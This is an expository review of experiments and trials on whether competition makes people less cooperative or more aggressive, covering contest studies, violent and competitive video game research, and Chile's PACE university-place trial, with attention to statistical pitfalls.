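Grosch, Ibañez and Viceisza (2022), in *Competition and prosociality*, ran an experiment with 619 workers, nearly all men, at a banana producer in Ghana whose managers were considering changing the bonus system. Each worker had an anonymous partner and assembled ballpoint pens for eight minutes. In the contest version, the partner who made more working pens got the higher payment. In the threshold version, anyone who made 40 pens got it, so a worker could succeed without beating anybody. In the random version, the higher payment was assigned by chance.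 The two payments were either far apart (15 and 5 Ghanaian cedis) or close together (12 and 8). An average day's wage was about 18 cedis.

Before and after the pens, the workers played a two-person public goods game and repeatedly chose how to divide money. Their choices about dividing money were used to calculate their *social value orientation*, an angle that increases with how much a person gives to the partner relative to himself.

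When the payments were far apart, public goods contributions were 5.6 percent lower after the contest than after the threshold version, and the angle fell by 4.2 degrees from an average of about 22. Both changes are about 0.14 SD. When the payments were close together, the contest made no difference. The drop in contributions came mainly from winners, who gave less than people who had earned the same money by reaching the threshold. Winners also expected their partners to give less, but this explained little of the effect. Grosch and colleagues suggest that beating someone makes people feel entitled.

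Each worker played the games with their rival from the contest, so the stinginess the contest caused may not extend to other people. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how competing colleagues treat each other than of how competition changes the way people treat strangers.

The evidence is also fragile. Grosch and colleagues assigned whole sessions to each version of the experiment, 7 to 10 per version, and the groups ended up differing in age, sex and education. The effects with the large pay gap were significant at first. After a correction for testing several outcomes, they stayed significant only if the researchers did not also adjust for differences between the workers. The effect on social value orientation disappeared in two alternative analyses. At best, the results hint that high stakes matter.

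*The effect of contest participation and contest outcome on subsequent prosocial behavior* (Moyal and Ritov, 2020) tested generosity between strangers. Its 357 online participants answered timed questions, either as a simple game or as a contest for a place in a $5 raffle. The researchers told contestants at random that they had won or lost. Everyone then played a dictator game in which they imagined having $10 and decided how much to give to another participant. People who had played the simple game gave $3.36, losers $2.97 and winners $2.37. Because winning was random, the difference between winners and losers can't be due to better players being less generous. Moyal and Ritov report the same pattern in a later experiment with real money.

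In the last experiment, participants shared out work instead of money. Winners were less generous than losers when the instructions asked how much to *give*, but not when they asked how to *divide*. A lasting loss of concern for others should appear with either wording.

All of these experiments compare competition with working alone or for a fixed standard. A laboratory experiment with 160 students in Edinburgh also tested cooperation. Pairs of students identified euro coins for five minutes. Some earned 20p for each coin they identified, some pooled their earnings with a teammate, and some competed, with the better player earning 40p per coin and the other nothing. Afterward, teammates put an average of £5.25 out of £10 into a common pot with their partner, rivals £4.42 and individually paid students £3.33. Rivals contributed more than individually paid students, contrary to the worry about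 competition, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other students in the same experiment chose between pairs of payments for themselves and their partner. When giving cost them money, rivals were about as generous as individually paid students. But they were more likely to refuse their partner extra money when giving it would have cost them nothing, and even when giving it would have increased their own earnings. This suggests competitiveness or spite rather than greed. Only 24 students received each kind of pay, and the partner was again the rival.

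### Competition or unequal reward

A contest sets people against a rival, makes their pay uncertain, and leaves one person with more than another. A lottery has the last two features but no rival. Comparing contests with lotteries should therefore show whether the rivalry or the other features matter, but the experiments have produced conflicting results.

| | Buser and Dreber | Grosch and colleagues | Moyal and Ritov |
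|---|---|---|---|
| Who could benefit | Strangers | The rival | A stranger |
| Effect of the contest | Lower contributions | Lower only with a large pay gap | Smaller gifts |
| Effect of an unequal reward decided by luck | As large as the contest's | About as large for contributions, smaller for social value orientation | None |
| Whose behavior changed | Winners and losers | Mainly winners, in the public goods game | Mainly winners |

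The lottery in Buser and Dreber reduced contributions slightly more than the contest did, which suggests that unequal or uncertain pay is enough to reduce them. But the margin of error on the comparison is about 5 cents either way, so the contest could have reduced contributions by as much as 4 cents more than the lottery, which would be most of the contest's effect.

Moyal and Ritov ran their raffle without a contest on 363 new participants. Neither the chance of a place in the raffle nor the news of getting one affected how much people gave, so Moyal and Ritov attribute the earlier drop to the contest. This conflicts less directly with the lottery result than it seems to, because people in the lottery had worked for two minutes and could lose all their pay for it, while people in the raffle had done nothing and could only gain. Unfairness may make people hold back when it affects someone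 who has worked.

The Edinburgh experiment had a similar follow-up, in which 80 people online did the coin task either as a contest or for pay that was just as unequal but decided by luck. Contestants still made more envious and spiteful choices, but they put about as much in the common pot as the others. The evidence that rivalry has a separate effect therefore comes largely from how people treat their rival. Unequal pay alone seems to affect cooperation about as much as a contest does.

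The results also conflict on whether winning or losing makes people less generous. Winners were less generous in the Ghanaian and raffle contests. In an earlier experiment by Chen, which Buser and Dreber describe, losers were less likely to donate 10 cents to charity and winners were unaffected. In an experiment by Kidd and colleagues, which Moyal and Ritov describe, winners of a four-person contest donated more than the others, though they had also won more money.

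### Rules that make cooperation pay

Some experiments reward or punish cooperation itself. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas under rules that either supported cooperation or didn't, then measured how they treated strangers in games played only once. People who had practiced under the cooperative rules were more generous afterward.

The rules can do this through the chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets 1. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that the partner cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. Cooperating throughout earns an average total of 5 / (1 − *p*), while defecting from the start earns 7 + 3*p* / (1 − *p*).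 Cooperation pays better when *p* is above one half, so a selfish player would learn to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones.

In a game played once with a stranger, neither lesson applies, and a selfish player should defect either way. If people carry over habits from the repeated game, that is a spillover. It fits habit formation better than the effect of an economics lesson does, because nobody told the players how to behave. But the result is about rewarding cooperation, not about contests. Players were also tested shortly after the practice, and a habit formed in minutes might fade as quickly.

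### Forty-five tests of the same question

Each of these experiments tested a single design chosen by its researchers. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited many teams to design an experiment on the question "Does competition affect moral behavior?" Of the 95 teams that submitted a design, they randomly selected 50, and 45 of those delivered a working experiment. Each experiment had one group that competed and one that did not, used real money, involved no deception and took at most 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 18,123 people from Prolific, an online recruitment site, to the experiments, about 400 to each. They published their plan in advance and reported every result, so publication bias could not distort the average.

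The experiments used different tasks, rewards and measures of behavior. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and those in the competition group earned a bonus for reporting a higher score than another person. The experiment measured how much they lied. In another, people positioned sliders and then divided 50p between themselves and a charity. In the competition group, the best of 25 won £10 for the slider task. In a third, people earned symbolic medals for encoding words and could then raise or lower other players' money at a small cost to themselves.

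On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, by 0.086 SD, with a margin of error from 0.027 to 0.144. With an effect of that size, about 53 percent of people in competition would score below the average of those not competing. Individually, seven designs showed a significant harmful effect at the 5 percent level, and two showed a significant beneficial effect.

Some of this variation is chance, because 400 people give an imprecise estimate, but the results varied far more than chance would produce. The researchers assigned people to designs at random and analyzed every design in the same way, so the extra variation had to come from the designs. This is *design heterogeneity*, and Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have an SD of 0.169 across designs, twice the size of the average effect.

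To see what that implies, suppose the true effects follow a bell curve. Then 95 percent of them lie within

−0.086 ± 1.96 × 0.169,

or from about −0.42 to +0.25. At one end, competition does clear harm, and at the other it makes people behave noticeably better. An effect of zero is 0.086 / 0.169 = 0.51 SD above the average, and about 30 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. So in roughly three out of ten reasonable designs, competition would do no harm at all. The figure is itself uncertain. If the true average were at the weak end of its margin of error, the share would be about 44 percent, and at the strong end about 20 percent.

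A researcher who runs a single experiment also has to deal with chance. A design with 400 participants has a standard error of about 0.108, so the total uncertainty is

√(0.169² + 0.108²) ≈ 0.20.

The estimate from one such experiment could therefore fall anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31, and about one in three would show competition improving behavior. This spread makes the disagreements among the contest experiments much less puzzling. The drops of 0.17 SD in Buser and Dreber and about 0.3 SD in Moyal and Ritov both fall inside the range. Both could be correct for their own designs but poor guides to the effect of competition in general.

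To find out what makes a design harmful, Huber and colleagues sorted the designs by the kind of behavior measured, whether winning earned money, and whether the moral choice could affect who won. Together, these features explained only about 6 percent of the variation between designs. Demiral and colleagues describe the results as showing that comparing oneself with others does harm but competing to improve oneself doesn't. That may be true, but none of the three features captures that distinction.

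In 26 of the 45 designs, including the one with the puzzle scores, behaving badly could help a person win. Those designs test whether people cheat to get ahead, which few people doubt. Only the other 19 test for a spillover, meaning an effect of competition on behavior that doesn't help a person win. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two sets, but they had too few designs to detect a modest one. The average spillover effect could be smaller than 0.086 SD.

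There are other reasons to think the average may be a little high. In four designs, competition changed how many people dropped out partway, and the estimate from the other 41 is 0.066 SD. The teams also rated one another's designs, and the average effect was statistically significant only in the lower-rated half. But in most designs people competed online against anonymous strangers for a few pounds, and a contest against a colleague for a promotion might matter much more to them.

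The best way to deal with design heterogeneity is to use many designs. If the researchers had put all 18,123 people into a single one of the 45 designs, sampling error would have been small, but the result would still typically have differed from the average across designs by about 0.17 SD. Spreading the same people over 45 designs reduced that uncertainty to about 0.03 SD.

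## Short experiments with violent and competitive video games

Psychologists have studied aggression and video games since the 1980s, and many of their experiments resemble the contest experiments. The researchers randomly assign people to play a violent or nonviolent game for 10 or 15 minutes, then give them a chance to do something unpleasant to a stranger. These studies mainly examined violence, but some also tested competition.

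### How a game might teach aggression

Most of these experiments are based on the General Aggression Model of the psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman. *The Effect of Video Game Competition and Violence on Aggressive Behavior* (Adachi and Willoughby, 2011) summarizes how the model explains the effect of a single session. In the model, a person's traits, such as hostility, combine with the situation, such as a violent game, to change the person's thoughts, feelings and bodily arousal. Hostile thoughts, anger and a racing heart then make an aggressive act more likely.

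Aggressive thoughts matter most for learning. Willoughby and colleagues describe them as a network in memory, where activating one thought activates others linked to it. Someone who has just spent ten minutes expecting attacks and shooting first may take an accidental shove for a deliberate one. Each session also rehearses the same expectations and responses, which makes them easier to call up, until the player expects hostility and reacts to it out of habit, even without a game as a reminder. Johannes and colleagues describe a similar route through arousal, in which players leave session after session worked up and angry until anger becomes a regular part of their lives, but they note that many scholars find this implausible.

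If rehearsing attacks can teach aggression, rehearsing victories over rivals might teach competitiveness in the same way, so the theory is relevant to competitive training in general.

Critics explain the results of the same experiments without assuming that players learn anything. Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, point out that violent games may also be more competitive or frustrating, and that publication bias may have exaggerated the published effects. If frustration is the cause, a player who has just lost is only temporarily irritated.

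Both accounts allow for more aggression right after play, so short experiments can't distinguish between them. Adachi and Willoughby cite an experiment in which the effect of a violent game lasted only 5 to 10 minutes.

### The noise-blast task

Most of these experiments measure aggression with the *competitive reaction time task*. After the video game, researchers tell participants that they will play a reaction game against someone in another room. In each round, both players race to press a button when a signal appears, and the winner punishes the loser with a blast of noise. Participants choose how loud the blast is, usually on a scale from 1 to 10, and often how long it lasts. In many versions the loudest setting is about 95 decibels, like a subway train 60 meters away. The opponent doesn't exist, and a computer decides who wins each of the (typically 25) rounds and which blasts the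 participant hears. Researchers count louder and longer blasts as more aggressive.

In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) found that researchers had turned these settings into a score in at least 13 ways. Some used only the first round, because the participant had not yet heard a blast and so had nothing to avenge. Others averaged all the rounds, counted the settings of 8 or more, or multiplied the volume by the square root of the duration. One team calculated four scores and found a significant difference on one, but wrote of a "convergence of findings."

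Elson and colleagues applied the published scoring methods to data from three experiments of their own. In the largest, with 214 students, no method showed a significant effect of violence. In another, 84 people played a shooting game with either a grenade launcher and gory deaths or a toy gun that fired tennis balls. Here the conclusion depended on the score:

| Score | Result for players of the violent version | p-value |
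|---|---|---|
| Number of loud blasts (8 to 10) | More, which suggests more aggression | below 0.001 |
| Number of quiet blasts (1 to 3) | More, which suggests less aggression | 0.002 |
| Average volume | No significant difference | 0.074 |
| Volume in the first round | No significant difference | 0.779 |

The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the game had no effect. The averages don't show the difference because very high and very low settings cancel out. Someone who chooses 9, 9, 1 and 1 has the same average as someone who chooses 5 four times.

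If a game had no effect and a researcher tried 13 unrelated scores, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 percent. The real scores overlap, so the risk is lower, but still well above 5 percent for anyone who picks a score after seeing the results. Warburton and Bushman defend the task in *The competitive reaction time task* (2019), arguing that its flexibility lets researchers test many hypotheses. That is a good reason to have several versions, as long as researchers choose the score before they collect the data. Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, offer free software for the task and a scoring method derived from data, which would leave researchers less choice.

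The task is also a contest, and a fixed score would not solve that problem. Adachi and Willoughby point out that a loud blast may slow the opponent's next reaction, so a participant who only wants to win has a reason to choose one. A questionnaire meant to reveal aggressive motives in the task includes the statement "I wanted to impair my opponent's performance in order to win more." Elson and colleagues found that participants' answers to this questionnaire explained 47 percent of the variation in their settings, but the desire to win and the desire to hurt fell into the same factor, so the questionnaire did not separate the two motives. In two of the three experiments, the opponent's previous setting also explained at least a third of the variation in a participant's choices.

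Suppose a competitive video game only makes people keener to win for the next few minutes. They would choose louder blasts in the noise-blast task, and the researcher would record more aggression. Because the task is itself a contest, this would not be a spillover, and it would be weak evidence of how the same people treat a stranger they have no reason to beat.

Some researchers defend the noise-blast measure by arguing that aggressive people choose louder blasts, though others have failed to find this. Elson and colleagues note that even if aggressive people do choose louder blasts, this would not show that the blasts measure aggression. Tedeschi and Quigley illustrated the problem with hot weather, which makes people drink more outside the laboratory and rate others more harshly inside it, even though harsh ratings are not a form of drinking.

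### Correcting for unpublished experiments

The meta-analysis *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (Anderson et al., 2010) found that playing a violent game and behaving aggressively had an average correlation of 0.21 in experiments. It reported larger effects in the better experiments and little sign of publication bias.

Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalyzed the data in 2017, and Hilgard summarized the results on his blog, Crystal Prison Zone (2017). Larger experiments had found smaller effects, and many results were only just significant. Hardly any of the experiments that the original team rated as best had a nonsignificant result, which suggests that such results were missing from the data. Stronger publication bias could therefore explain why those experiments showed larger effects.

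The table converts the estimates into standard deviations with the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. The last column is calculated assuming a bell curve.

| Estimate for short-term aggressive behavior | r | d | Players of violent games who are more aggressive than the average player of nonviolent games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original average | 0.21 | 0.43 | 67% |
| After trim-and-fill | 0.18 | 0.37 | 64% |
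| Highest estimate Hilgard's team considered plausible | 0.15 | 0.30 | 62% |
| After p-curve | 0.08 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Lowest estimate | 0.02 | 0.04 | 52% |

*Trim-and-fill* assumes the results should be symmetrical around the true effect. If small studies with weak results seem to be missing, it adds imaginary ones to restore the symmetry. *P-curve* uses only the significant results. If there is a real effect, p-values below 0.01 should be much more common than those between 0.04 and 0.05. If there is none, significant p-values should be spread evenly. The curve for the best-rated experiments was roughly flat, so either violent games have no effect or researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results became significant.

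The experiments were small, which explains how the average could be so far off. An experiment with 140 participants has an 80 percent chance of detecting the original effect with a one-sided test, but it would need about 960 if the p-curve estimate is right. Four out of five of the best-rated experiments had fewer than 140. With 70 people in each group, a difference must be about 0.33 SD to be significant in the usual two-sided test. If the true effect is 0.16 SD and only significant results get published, every published effect from experiments of that size is at least twice as large as the true one.

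Kepes, Bushman and Anderson (2017) acknowledged in their reply, *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, that selective publication seemed to have harmed knowledge of the subject. But after removing outliers and applying several corrections, they got estimates close to the original and concluded that the original was only modestly too high. Hilgard objected that one of their corrections, trim-and-fill, is known to correct too little, and that another, averaging the five most precise studies, probably doesn't remove all the bias either. Kepes and colleagues also used a model that assumes in advance how likely null results are to be published, and its assumptions may be too optimistic.

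Hilgard has the stronger argument about trim-and-fill, but p-curve can also mislead when the true effect varies between experiments, which is likely in a field with so many games and ways of scoring. The true average is probably smaller than the 2010 figure, but the published studies are too few and too small to show by how much.

A newer meta-analysis by Greitemeyer and Mügge, *Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014), combined 98 studies with 36,965 participants. They found that violent games and prosocial games, in which players help other characters, were both associated with social behavior, and concluded that the effect depends on a game's content. But if the problem is that some experiments were never published, adding more published ones doesn't solve it. In their own 2019 experiment, Hilgard and colleagues varied violence and difficulty and found no effect of either on aggressive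 behavior.

Hilgard and his coauthors did not dispute the surveys that follow players over time. He thought hundreds of hours of play could more plausibly change someone than 15 minutes could. In 2017 he was preparing a replication with Douglas Gentile, a colleague of Anderson's at Iowa State University.

### Violence or competition

To separate violence from competition, researchers need games that differ in one and match in the other. Carnagey and Anderson (2005) tried this with one car-racing game, *Carmageddon 2*. Some players earned points for destroying other cars, some lost points for it, and some could not touch the other cars. Adachi and Willoughby object that the players who earned points for destruction had two ways to compete, the race and a battle for survival, and that nobody asked them how competitive the game felt.

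Adachi and Willoughby therefore had students rate games for violence, competitiveness, difficulty and pace before using them in experiments. They also replaced the noise blasts with hot sauce. They told participants that someone who disliked spicy food would have to eat whatever sauce they prepared, though this person didn't exist. Participants chose how much sauce to give and how hot to make it. Making it hotter didn't help them win anything, so this measure, unlike the noise task, can detect a spillover.

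In their first experiment, 42 students played either *Conan*, a violent game of swords and axes, or *Fuel*, a racing game that the raters found equally competitive. The two groups gave almost identical amounts of sauce. But with 21 people per game, the experiment had only about a 28 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the 2010 average, so it is weak evidence on whether violence matters.

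The second experiment had 60 students, 15 for each of four games. The sauce score is the standardized amount plus the standardized hotness, so zero is average. Heart rate is in beats per minute.

| Game | Violence (1 to 7) | Competitiveness (1 to 7) | Sauce score | Change in heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mortal Kombat vs. DC Universe* (fighting) | 5.2 | 6.1 | 0.90 | +11.5 |
| *Fuel* (racing) | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.79 | +2.0 |
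| *Left 4 Dead 2* (shooting zombies) | 5.9 | 3.1 | −0.78 | −1.5 |
| *Marble Blast Ultra* (steering a marble) | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.91 | +0.8 |

Students who played the two more competitive games gave more or hotter sauce, whether or not the game was violent. Adachi and Willoughby concluded that competition rather than violence raises aggression in the short term, perhaps because it raises arousal. The table only weakly supports the arousal explanation, because *Mortal Kombat* raised heart rate almost six times as much as *Fuel* but the sauce scores were nearly the same.

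The effect is also suspiciously large. The gap between the competitive and the less competitive games is 0.8 to 1.2 SD, depending on how strongly amount and hotness were correlated. That is about ten times the average effect of competition in the 45 designs that Huber and colleagues collected. Small experiments that find an effect usually overestimate it. Adachi also ran the sessions in person, and an experimenter who knows the hypothesis can influence participants without meaning to. The four games differ in many ways that nobody rated, such as whether the enemy is human.

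Dowsett and Jackson (2019) avoided that last problem in *The Effect of Violence and Competition Within Video Games on Aggression* by making four versions of one game, with and without violence and with and without competition. Their 64 participants felt more aggressive after the competitive versions, especially if they lost, and violence made no difference. Neither violence nor competition changed how they behaved in the reaction time task. Dowsett and Jackson suggest that the task may be a poor measure, or that the feeling had faded by the time participants took it. The study was also small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect on behavior.

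The largest of these experiments is *Is It Only the Violence?* by Hawk and Ridge (2021). Their 408 participants played a violent or a nonviolent game that was either easy or difficult, and they competed and won, competed and lost, or didn't compete. Aggression was higher after competition, but violence, difficulty, and winning or losing had no significant effect. This is the best evidence that competition affects aggression more than violence does right after play, though the experiment could have missed a small effect of violence.

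In Breuer, Scharkow and Quandt's *Sore Losers* (2015), participants played a soccer video game against a skilled player who was secretly working for the researchers and had instructions to win or lose. Participants who lost chose longer noise blasts for him afterward, apparently because losing put them in a bad mood. Being mildly insulted by him had no such effect. This was the third dataset that Elson and colleagues rescored. Of the six scores they could calculate, only the one reported in *Sore Losers*, the length of the first blast, showed a significant effect of losing (p = 0.043). The other five differences were in the same direction, so losing may well have an effect, but the evidence is much weaker than the published result suggests.

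### Playing against a partner or with one

Other researchers keep the game the same and change only the relationship between the players. In 1995, Anderson and Morrow had pairs take turns at *Super Mario Brothers*, where players can attack the creatures they meet or avoid them. They told some pairs that the goal was to get further than the other person, and others that it was to get as far as possible together. The competing players killed significantly more creatures. However, killing creatures may have seemed the quickest way to win, and it didn't harm any real person.

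Schmierbach (2010) measured aggressive thoughts after people played the shooter *Halo* against another person, with a teammate against the computer, or alone against the computer. The players completed partial words, some of which could become either aggressive or harmless words ("KI__" could become "kill" or "kiss"). People who played against each other had the most aggressive thoughts, teammates had the fewest, and solo players were in between.

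Without the solo group, a gap between rivals and teammates could mean either that rivalry makes people more hostile or that teamwork makes them less so. The solo group fell between the other two, which suggests some of both. All three groups shot at opponents, so the violence was roughly the same, but rivals also shot at a person they knew to be real. Aggressive words are also very different from aggressive acts.

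### The American Psychological Association's position

The disagreement among researchers became public in 2015, when the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body of psychologists in the United States, took a side. According to PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015), an APA task force found a consistent relation between violent games and more aggressive behavior, thoughts and feelings, and less prosocial behavior and empathy. The task force found insufficient evidence of a link to crime. Its chair, Mark Appelbaum, told the APA's magazine, the Monitor on Psychology (2015), that researchers should now study people with several risk factors for violence, such as players who are also depressed or delinquent.

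A committee of the APA's media psychology division (Division 46) disagreed. In a statement, it advised officials and journalists not to blame acts of violence on games. It described giving people hot sauce or noise blasts as relatively minor aggression, and wrote that whether games cause even that was open to reasonable debate.

In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*, Ferguson, Copenhaver and Markey (2020) had difficulty reproducing the task force's meta-analysis. Ferguson said in an Association for Psychological Science press release, *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, that the evidence was not sufficient for the 2015 conclusions. He also co-wrote the more skeptical of the two longitudinal meta-analyses, so this was not an independent audit. But a meta-analysis that other researchers can't easily reproduce is a weak basis for an official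 position.

The APA's current position dates from the same year. A task force reviewed studies from January 2014 to April 2019 and described the effect on aggression as "consistent and, on average, small," Gamepur reports. In its revised resolution, the APA affirms a small, reliable association between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing (Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say* quotes the wording), but finds insufficient evidence that the games cause violent behavior. The APA revised the text because politicians and journalists had cited the 2015 version as proof that games cause violence, including mass shootings, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*.

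In *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020), the Technology Liberation Front welcomed the statement as a slow reversal. The statement was mostly a clarification, because the 2015 report had already separated aggression from violent crime, and the APA still holds that games and aggression are linked. In *Effects of Violent Video Games on Aggressive Behavior, Aggressive Cognition, Aggressive Affect* (2001), Anderson and Bushman warned that researchers and the public often use the same words to mean different things.

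Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating insufficient evidence that games cause violence as evidence that they don't. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024) calls the 2020 statement reasonable "when read carefully" but warns that such statements can muddle public understanding. Serious violence is so rare that an experiment with a few hundred students would almost never observe any, even if a game doubled the risk.

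## Randomized trials lasting weeks to years

A long randomized trial assigns some participants to weeks or years of competition, and researchers then measure how participants treat others after it ends, including people who had no part in it. Unlike a ten-minute experiment, such a trial can show the effects of long practice because habits have time to form. It also prevents participants from choosing the practice themselves, as they usually do in studies that follow people for years.

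Randomized trials this long are rare because they are expensive and few people will let a researcher decide how they spend months of their time. A trial in Chile comes closest to testing the question. Trials in Berlin, India and Iraq each lack something important, but they help in judging the Chilean result.

### University places for the top 15 percent

In 2014 the Chilean government introduced PACE, which guarantees university places to the top 15 percent of students at schools serving poor families. When it expanded the program in 2016, 221 more schools qualified, and the government chose 64 of them at random. Kosse and colleagues studied all 64, plus 64 control schools that they chose at random from the rest. The figures below come from their 2023 working paper. The published version appeared in the Journal of the European Economic Association in 2025.

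The trial covers students who were starting grade 11 when their school joined. The ranking used marks from grades 9 to 12, so students had two years left to improve their position. The government announced the program after the enrollment deadline, which kept families from choosing a school because of it. The average control school had 66 students in the year group, so a PACE school of that size would have about ten guaranteed places. These places were added to the ordinary ones, so nobody outside the program lost a chance of admission.

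A guaranteed university place was valuable to these students. In the control schools, only 33 percent of students in the top 15 percent got in through the ordinary route, and only 7 percent of the others did. A student in a PACE school who moved from just below the cutoff to just above it took a guaranteed place from a schoolmate.

At the end of grade 12, field workers visited the 128 schools and gave students a paper questionnaire with the three questions on trust, reciprocity and altruism. Kosse and colleagues had usable answers from 5,343 students. Four years later they sent an online questionnaire to those who had agreed to further contact, and 1,018 completed it. It repeated the three questions and added three about people in general and three about former schoolmates. The table gives the difference between PACE and control students, adjusted for earlier achievement, sex and poverty.

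| Measure | Students | Difference in SD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of school | 5,343 | −0.12 | −0.21 to −0.03 |
| Four years later, all questions | 1,018 | −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.02 |
| Four years later, people in general | 1,018 | −0.12 | −0.26 to +0.02 |
| Four years later, former schoolmates | 1,018 | −0.13 | −0.25 to −0.01 |

Before the adjustment, the difference at the end of school was 0.11 SD. Students in PACE schools happened to have slightly better test scores at the start, and students with better scores tend to describe themselves as more prosocial, so the raw comparison is slightly biased in favor of the PACE schools.

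If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 SD means that a random student from the control schools would score as more prosocial than a random student from the PACE schools about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The 53% is Φ(0.12 / √2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point.

Returning favors fell most (0.12 SD). Trust and willingness to help each fell by about 0.07 SD, though the drop in willingness to help was significant only at the 10 percent level. The effect was larger among boys (0.14 SD) than girls (0.09 SD), which Kosse and colleagues consider consistent with earlier experiments. But both estimates have a margin of error of at least 0.10 SD, so the difference could easily be chance.

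The rise from 0.12 to 0.15 SD doesn't show that the effect grew, because the later score combines nine questions instead of three and is therefore less noisy.

### Why 5,343 students count as about 2,270

The government assigned whole schools to the program, not individual students. Students in the same school share teachers, friends and a neighborhood, so their answers tend to be alike, and a second student from one school adds less information than a student from another school. Treating all 5,343 students as independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

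The size of the problem depends on the *intracluster correlation*, the share of the total variation that lies between schools rather than between students in the same school. In the Chilean data it was 0.033 at the end of school, with an average of 42 students per school. The correction, called the *design effect*, is

1 + (42 − 1) × 0.033 = 2.35.

Dividing 5,343 by 2.35 gives about 2,270, so the sample provides about as much information as 2,270 unrelated students would. This correction raises the standard error of a simple comparison between two halves of the sample from about 0.027 to 0.042 SD. An effect of 0.12 SD would then be 2.9 standard errors from zero instead of 4.4. Kosse and colleagues' own standard error is 0.044 SD, which puts the effect 2.7 standard errors from zero.

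If schoolmates were no more alike than strangers, the correlation would be 0, the design effect would be 1, and the effective sample would be all 5,343 students. If all students in a school gave identical answers, the correlation would be 1, the design effect would be 42, and the effective sample would be only 127, about one student per school. With 42 students per school, even a correlation of 0.033 more than halves the effective sample.

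Four years later, the average was 8 students per school and the correlation within schools had fallen to 0.001, so the design effect was 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.001 = 1.007. The 1,018 students therefore provided almost as much information as the same number of independent students would. The trial lost 81 percent of its students between the two surveys, but its effective sample size fell by only about 55 percent, so the later estimates aren't much less precise.

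The correlation between schoolmates' answers fell over time, and four years after leaving, their answers were hardly more alike than those of strangers. Most of a school's effect on its students' answers therefore seems to have worn off, while the effect of PACE apparently had not. This is reason for only some doubt about the PACE effect, because the correlation is a rough estimate based on 8 students per school.

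The trial was also only just large enough. Kosse and colleagues calculate that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD at the end of school and 0.18 SD at the follow-up. At the follow-up, only estimates of at least 0.12 SD could be significant, so the real effect is probably somewhat smaller than the reported one.

### Whether a trait changed

Kosse and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that the follow-up suggests "a change in traits and not only in behavior." This is a strong claim, because the trial never observed behavior. It only recorded, on two occasions, what students said about themselves and other people.

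Self-descriptions could change without any change in conduct. A student who has watched schoolmates guard their notes for two years may trust people less but still help anyone who asks. Lower expectations of others can't fully explain the change, because the questions about returning favors and helping others are about the student himself. But those answers could also change without a change in conduct, because students may judge their own helpfulness against what they see around them or become more willing to admit that they don't always help.

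Kosse and colleagues tested whether PACE students answered more carelessly, for example because the contest had tired them out. Weaker students were more likely to tick the same number for all three questions, but PACE students were no more likely to do so than control students, and the two groups' scores were equally spread out. The questionnaires didn't mention the government, so gratitude for the program shouldn't have affected the answers much. These checks make careless or strategic answering unlikely, but they don't show that the answers match how students behave.

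The nearest thing to evidence about students' behavior is a survey that Chile's education ministry ran at the start of grade 12, a year into the contest. Students rated whether classmates supported them when they had trouble learning, whether they fought during group work, and whether teachers should get everyone to participate. Kosse and colleagues combined the answers into a score for how competitive the school felt, and PACE students scored 0.09 SD higher. The score is a poor measure of competition, since none of the three questions mentions it. But two of them ask how classmates treat one another, so the result suggests that students in PACE schools were a little less helpful, at least to their rivals.

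Teachers' answers were more relevant but less precise. In the control schools, 26 percent of teachers agreed that there was a lot of competition for the best grades, and the share in PACE schools was about 11 percentage points higher. With only 165 teachers, that difference could be due to chance.

#### The missing students

The follow-up included 1,018 students, 19 percent of those in the first analysis and 11 percent of the roughly 9,000 in the original year groups. Many email addresses and phone numbers no longer worked, and Kosse and colleagues could offer only a raffle for three iPads as an incentive to respond. Students with better test scores were more likely to respond. Only 704 of the 1,018 had been in the bottom 85 percent of their class before the contest, so the top 15 percent made up about twice their normal share.

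Kosse and colleagues checked whether the two groups had lost different kinds of students. PACE students were about as likely as control students to answer the follow-up, and achievement, sex and poverty affected response in much the same way in both groups. Weighting the respondents to resemble the original students barely changed the estimates.

They also calculated *Lee bounds*, a worst-case range that accounts for unequal response rates. The share of students who answered the follow-up was about 1 percentage point higher in the PACE group than in the comparison group. The method removes the extra students from the PACE group, first by dropping its most prosocial members and then by dropping its least prosocial ones instead, and recalculates the difference each time. The difference ranges from −0.23 to −0.03 SD at the follow-up and from −0.29 to −0.01 SD at the end of school.

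Both ranges stay below zero, but the less negative end of each is well within the margin of error of zero. The method also adjusts only for the small gap between the two response rates, and it assumes that the program pushed everyone's willingness to respond in the same direction. It can't rule out that different kinds of people responded in each group, even though the response rates were similar. Perhaps control students answered mainly because they like to be helpful, while PACE students answered mainly because they had done well and enjoyed talking about it. Nonresponse is a particular problem for an unpaid survey about kindness because answering it is itself a small favor.

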